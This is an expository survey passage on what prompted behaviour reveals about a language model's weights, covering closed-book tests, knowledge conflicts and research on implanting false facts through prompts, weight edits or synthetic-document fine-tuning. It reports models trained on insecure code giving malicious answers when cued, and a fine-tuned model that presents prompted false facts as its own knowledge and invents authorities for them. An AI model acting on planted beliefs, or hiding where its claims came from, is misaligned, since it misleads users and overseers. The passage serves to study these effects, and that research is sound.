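### What a prompted result says about the weights

On one view, prompting only selects behaviour that training has already put in the weights, so a prompted result shows what is there. The opening for Olmo fits this view well. A choice among 20 candidates carries about 4.3 bits, and the same choice was used for all 500 problems, so the opening can't have supplied the solutions. Olmo solved 94.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts without the opening and 95.4% with it, so the opening mainly changed how often the model did something it could already do.

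This reasoning fails for prompts that carry more information. When a model answers questions about an invented dictionary or recognises valid strings in a new formal language, the weights supply the ability to use the examples, but the facts or rules come from the prompt. In a task that mixes the two, Bigelow and colleagues swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. The model could already judge the sentences, but it had to learn the labels' new meanings from examples in the prompt. As with memorised text, working out what the weights contributed requires subtracting what the prompt supplied.

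The opposite view is that prompted behaviour is no evidence about the model without the prompt. If a model acts maliciously after being told to, perhaps it has only shown that it follows instructions. The "chicken" experiment gives this view some support. After that training, the probability of the model beginning its answer with "Okay" had fallen from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. When Wang and colleagues supplied the word, the model solved 38.3% of the problems, compared with 23.3% when no opening was supplied. A model can therefore respond well to a prompt that it would almost never produce itself.

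How a model responds to a prompt can still help predict how it behaves without one. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, how well an instruction brought out a behaviour helped predict how the model would behave without that instruction after training. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the number of examples needed to reach 50% depends on b, which also sets the probability with no examples. If γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a model that needs 16 examples to reach 50% has b = −4, which gives a probability of 1.8% with no examples. Estimating b requires measurements at many different numbers of examples, because a single prompted answer can't separate b from the other constants.

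Inoculated models trained on insecure code rarely gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when they had an ordinary system prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out such answers, although it contains no instruction to be malicious and wasn't in the training data. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have missed this, so it is worth testing models both with and without such prompts.

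## What a model knows and what it is given

People often say that a model knows what is in its weights and is merely given what is in its context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a simple case where this rule works: the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained in 2025 would answer "Argentina" from its weights, and would have a basis for answering "Spain" only if its prompt included the news.

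Experiments give reasons to doubt two things the rule implies. One is that questioning a model with nothing else in its context shows what it knows. The other is that a fact it gets from its prompt never counts as its own knowledge.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

In a closed-book test, a model receives only a question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced this approach for language models of up to 11 billion parameters, which had to "look up" the answers in their weights. The paper contrasts it with the open-book tests that were usual at the time, in which a model was given a passage containing the answer or could retrieve one.

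A correct closed-book answer is good evidence that the weights hold the fact, unless the question reveals the answer, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that they don't. Open-book tests measure how well a model uses a text, though a correct answer may still have come from the weights.

*NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two tests on a family of small models whose training data is public. All the models did much better when given a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their own training data. The relative gain was smaller for larger models, which had stored more of the answers.

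*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they store as few facts as possible. Without a passage to consult, a 1.7-billion-parameter model of this kind answered 3.9% of the factual questions in the LAMA test set, compared with 34.7% for a model trained on the original text. But when answering from a supplied passage, the anonymised models had confidence that matched their accuracy better, with an average error of 0.091, compared with 0.128 for models trained on the original text. Reading a passage evidently doesn't require many stored facts.

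Using information in the context requires knowing what words mean and how sentences fit together, which the anonymised models still had to learn. Familiar names and symbols also help, as the experiments with nonsense celebrities and rare tokens showed.

### Stored facts that need a cue

A model may produce a stored fact after one prompt and fail to produce it after another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using different definitions for encoding a fact and knowing it. For each fact f, they wrote two prompts, E_f, that contain the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. They also wrote four ordinary questions, Q_f, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. If g(q) is the share of correct answers to q, then

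$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two prompts, and knows the fact only if it passes all four questions.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first, and 11–12% even with reasoning. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it could recall 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

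The definitions of encoding and recall produce some of the gap between them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one prompt or question, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. Answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still makes recall look worse relative to encoding.

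The results for reasoning are harder to explain this way. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they didn't encode. The questions needed no chain of inference, so reasoning probably helped the models find answers they had already stored. The models were also as good at picking answers from a list for reversed questions as for direct ones, which suggests that the reversal curse affects recall more than recognition.

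*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning helps. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, and the related facts it recalls along the way serve as cues that make the right one easier to reach. Invented facts in the reasoning make the final answer less accurate.

Some stored knowledge may never appear in a model's answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by pairing each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. The score can be the model's probability of writing the answer, or its probability of calling the answer true when asked. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as the model processes the question and answer.

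One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
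| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

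Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it shouldn't have learned these answers itself. But it reads activations computed with a possible answer already in the context, so it tests whether the model can recognise an answer, which is easier than recalling one. The probe also outperforms asking the model whether an answer is true. That method supplies the same cue, so this result is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's responses.

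A model may also need to learn how to use a cue. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which the model should continue with "Greece". The fact has to come from the weights, while the examples show that the answer should be a country rather than, say, a date.

In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial encyclopedia entries for 256 subjects with eight attributes each. Strings of filler tokens indicated which attribute came next, much as "is in" suggests that a place will follow. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy was near zero when the filler was missing and it had to work out the attribute from examples.

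Fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects largely solved the problem, including for the other half. Fine-tuning didn't test the model on facts about the other half, so the model seems to have learned a new way to reach facts already in its weights. Ordinary pretraining text contains many lists and tables, which may teach large models to do this without separate fine-tuning.

### When the weights and the context disagree

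In a knowledge conflict, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London".

A good test first asks the question alone, to find out what the model answers without any added text. It then adds a text that contradicts that answer and counts how often the model follows the text, keeps its stored answer or gives another answer. Without the first step, a model that never learned the fact looks the same as one that follows the text over what it learned. For example, Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters almost never kept a stored answer about who wrote a book when the text contradicted it. But these models also couldn't name the author when asked the question alone.

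*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger models on 450 questions, many of them about creative works, such as who directed a film. When a false statement came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the statement, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

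In that second version, better-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement 84.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 53.8% for the best known. Part of this difference could be reasonable, because a model's first answer about an obscure film may be a guess. Instructions mattered even more. Models told to use only the document nearly always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

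*Task Matters* (2025) similarly reports that contradictory text lowers performance even on tasks that require only stored knowledge. Performance drops further when the text is more plausible.

Fouilhé and colleagues used short prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" with 31 open models and six kinds of fact. Larger models kept their stored answers more often, but other changes could have a much bigger effect:

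| Change | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Post-training of Qwen3 | stored answer 12.7 points less common |
| Post-training of Ministral 3 Instruct | stored answer 20.9 points more common |
| Rewording the question | frequency of the stored answer changes by up to 95 points |
| A passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim | context's answer more likely in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points |
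| 128 tokens about plant cells before the question, Pythia 2.8B | context's answer rises from 29% to 93% |
| The same text, Ministral 3 | context's answer falls by up to 38.8 points |

The paper's abstract gives the effect of rewording as up to 80 points, which is still so large that a single prompt can't establish whether a model generally relies more on its weights or its context. Augenstein (2026) also points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that a model's weights can already contain conflicting facts.

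The mechanism is only partly clear. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into scores for the stored answer and the answer in the context. In every model family, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the network. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes attention retrieving the answer from the context and the MLP layers then promoting it. The MLP layers therefore promote answers from the context as well as stored facts. Adding a steering vector brought back the stored answer in at most 43% to 70% of cases, depending on the test.

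Researchers have also looked for attention heads that favour either the weights or the context. Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that "context heads" and "memory heads" can switch roles after a small change in the conflict between the two sources. Turning off one head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model favour either source.

### Implanting a fact by prompt, edit or training

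An answer that follows the prompt doesn't show that the model treats the prompt's claim as true. A person who reads "The capital of Poland is London" and then a question about Poland's capital might say "London" because it seems to be a reading exercise. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore tested what else a model does with a false fact. They compared three ways of implanting one in Llama 3.3 70B:

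- a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible;
- AlphaEdit, a method that changes particular associations directly in the weight matrices;
- fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that assume the fact is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

The 24 facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven, and another was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends indirectly on oven temperature. The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

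| Test | System prompt | Direct edit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | usually | rarely | usually |
| Keeps to the fact when challenged | often gives way | often gives way | usually, except for the least plausible facts |
| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods | detects them | detects them | misses the most plausible ones |

Beliefs from synthetic documents could still be inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Even if a probe can detect an implanted belief, the model may still hold it. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe partly responded to how unusual a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

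These results don't support a simple ranking of weights above context, because AlphaEdit also stored the facts in the weights and performed worst. The comparison between the prompt and the documents is also uneven, since a single prompt provides far less evidence than 40,000 varied documents. The prompt is also visible to the model, which can identify it as the source of a doubtful claim. Giving up a claim that rests on one unsupported message may be the right response to a good objection.

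Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) tried to get the effect of synthetic documents while leaving the fact in the context. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in a marked section of the prompt. They then put new facts in that section and asked about them. On simple questions, the original model used the fact without naming the prompt as its source in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

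The model had not been trained on these new facts. It had learned to treat whatever appeared in that part of the prompt as its own knowledge, so how deeply it relied on a fact in context depended on its weights. The effect was still weaker than that of fine-tuning on documents about each fact, especially when the model was challenged. It was also weaker for events after the training data ended, which the model more often attributed to the prompt.

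Their score counts an answer as a failure if the model accepts the fact but says where it came from. The original model nearly always did this, so its low score partly reflects accurate attribution. Sutradhar and Roger also converted activations in the middle layers into words. The original model's activations produced words such as "false" and "wrong" when it processed a false fact, while the fine-tuned model's rarely did. This is evidence that the fine-tuning changed more than the wording of the answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this makes its later scores harder to trust.

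### Three accounts of knowledge

Whether a model knows any of these facts depends on what knowledge requires. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five definitions from philosophy to language models. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions. Two of the accounts below draw on ideas in that paper and in the experiments above, and the third comes from a 1998 article by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. For a true fact, such as Spain's win in 2026, they have these implications:

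| Account | Fact in the weights | Fact in a system prompt | Fact in a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disposition | known if the model can use it in response to many different questions | known by the model with that prompt, if it relies on the fact steadily | known only while the document is in the context |
| Justified true belief | hard to justify, because the source is usually hard to trace | justified if there is reason to trust whoever wrote the prompt | easiest to justify, because the model can cite the document |
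| Use by the whole system | known if the system can readily recall it | known by the product that always includes the prompt | known if the system reliably finds the document and relies on it |

A standing disposition is a lasting readiness to act in certain ways. People know their own address while asleep because they would give it if someone woke them and asked. Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowing is similar, since it requires a model to correctly answer differently worded questions in both directions. By that standard, a model can store a fact without knowing it.

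The disposition may belong to the weights alone or to the weights together with a system prompt. A model f(θ, c) with a fixed system prompt s answers a question q with f(θ, s + q), and this combination has dispositions of its own. For example, it could answer "Spain" however the question is worded, but only while the prompt is present. The rule that a model knows only what is in its weights assumes that "the model" means the weights alone.

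If knowledge is justified true belief, the false facts in these experiments cannot be knowledge, however firmly a model holds to them. A model's weights can also stop containing a piece of knowledge without changing. For example, "Argentina are the world champions" became false when Spain won the final.

Fierro and colleagues treat a model as believing a claim if its confidence in the claim is high compared with the alternatives. One of their stricter definitions requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. The model with two views of gravity fails this test, but so would anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem. They also give a more practical version, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin, that covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors.

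They suggest that a model could justify a claim by giving its reasoning or citing a source, or that researchers could trace the claim to its training data. For justification, the usual rule is almost reversed, because a retrieved document can supply a reason anyone can check, while the source of a fact in the weights is hard to find. Saying "according to the document" then counts in the model's favour. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the fine-tuned model treated a false fact from its prompt as its own knowledge and invented authorities to support it, so it behaved more like a believer without having any better justification.

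Clark and Chalmers imagined a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, as someone with a good memory would have, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. They also suggest that he had consciously accepted the information at some point, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

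A system prompt is fairly close to Otto's notebook, since it is present in every run and the model can use it immediately. The comparison still holds when the model names the prompt as its source, because Otto could also say that he got the address from his notebook. It is weaker when the model gives up the information at the first challenge, because Otto trusts his notebook as readily as other people trust their memories.

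A document that a system fetches once is more like a library book than Otto's notebook. But if a product always checks the latest results before answering questions about sport, and relies on what it finds, the argument applies to the product as a whole. Two products built on the same weights could then know different things, and one could stop knowing who the world champions are when its search service fails.
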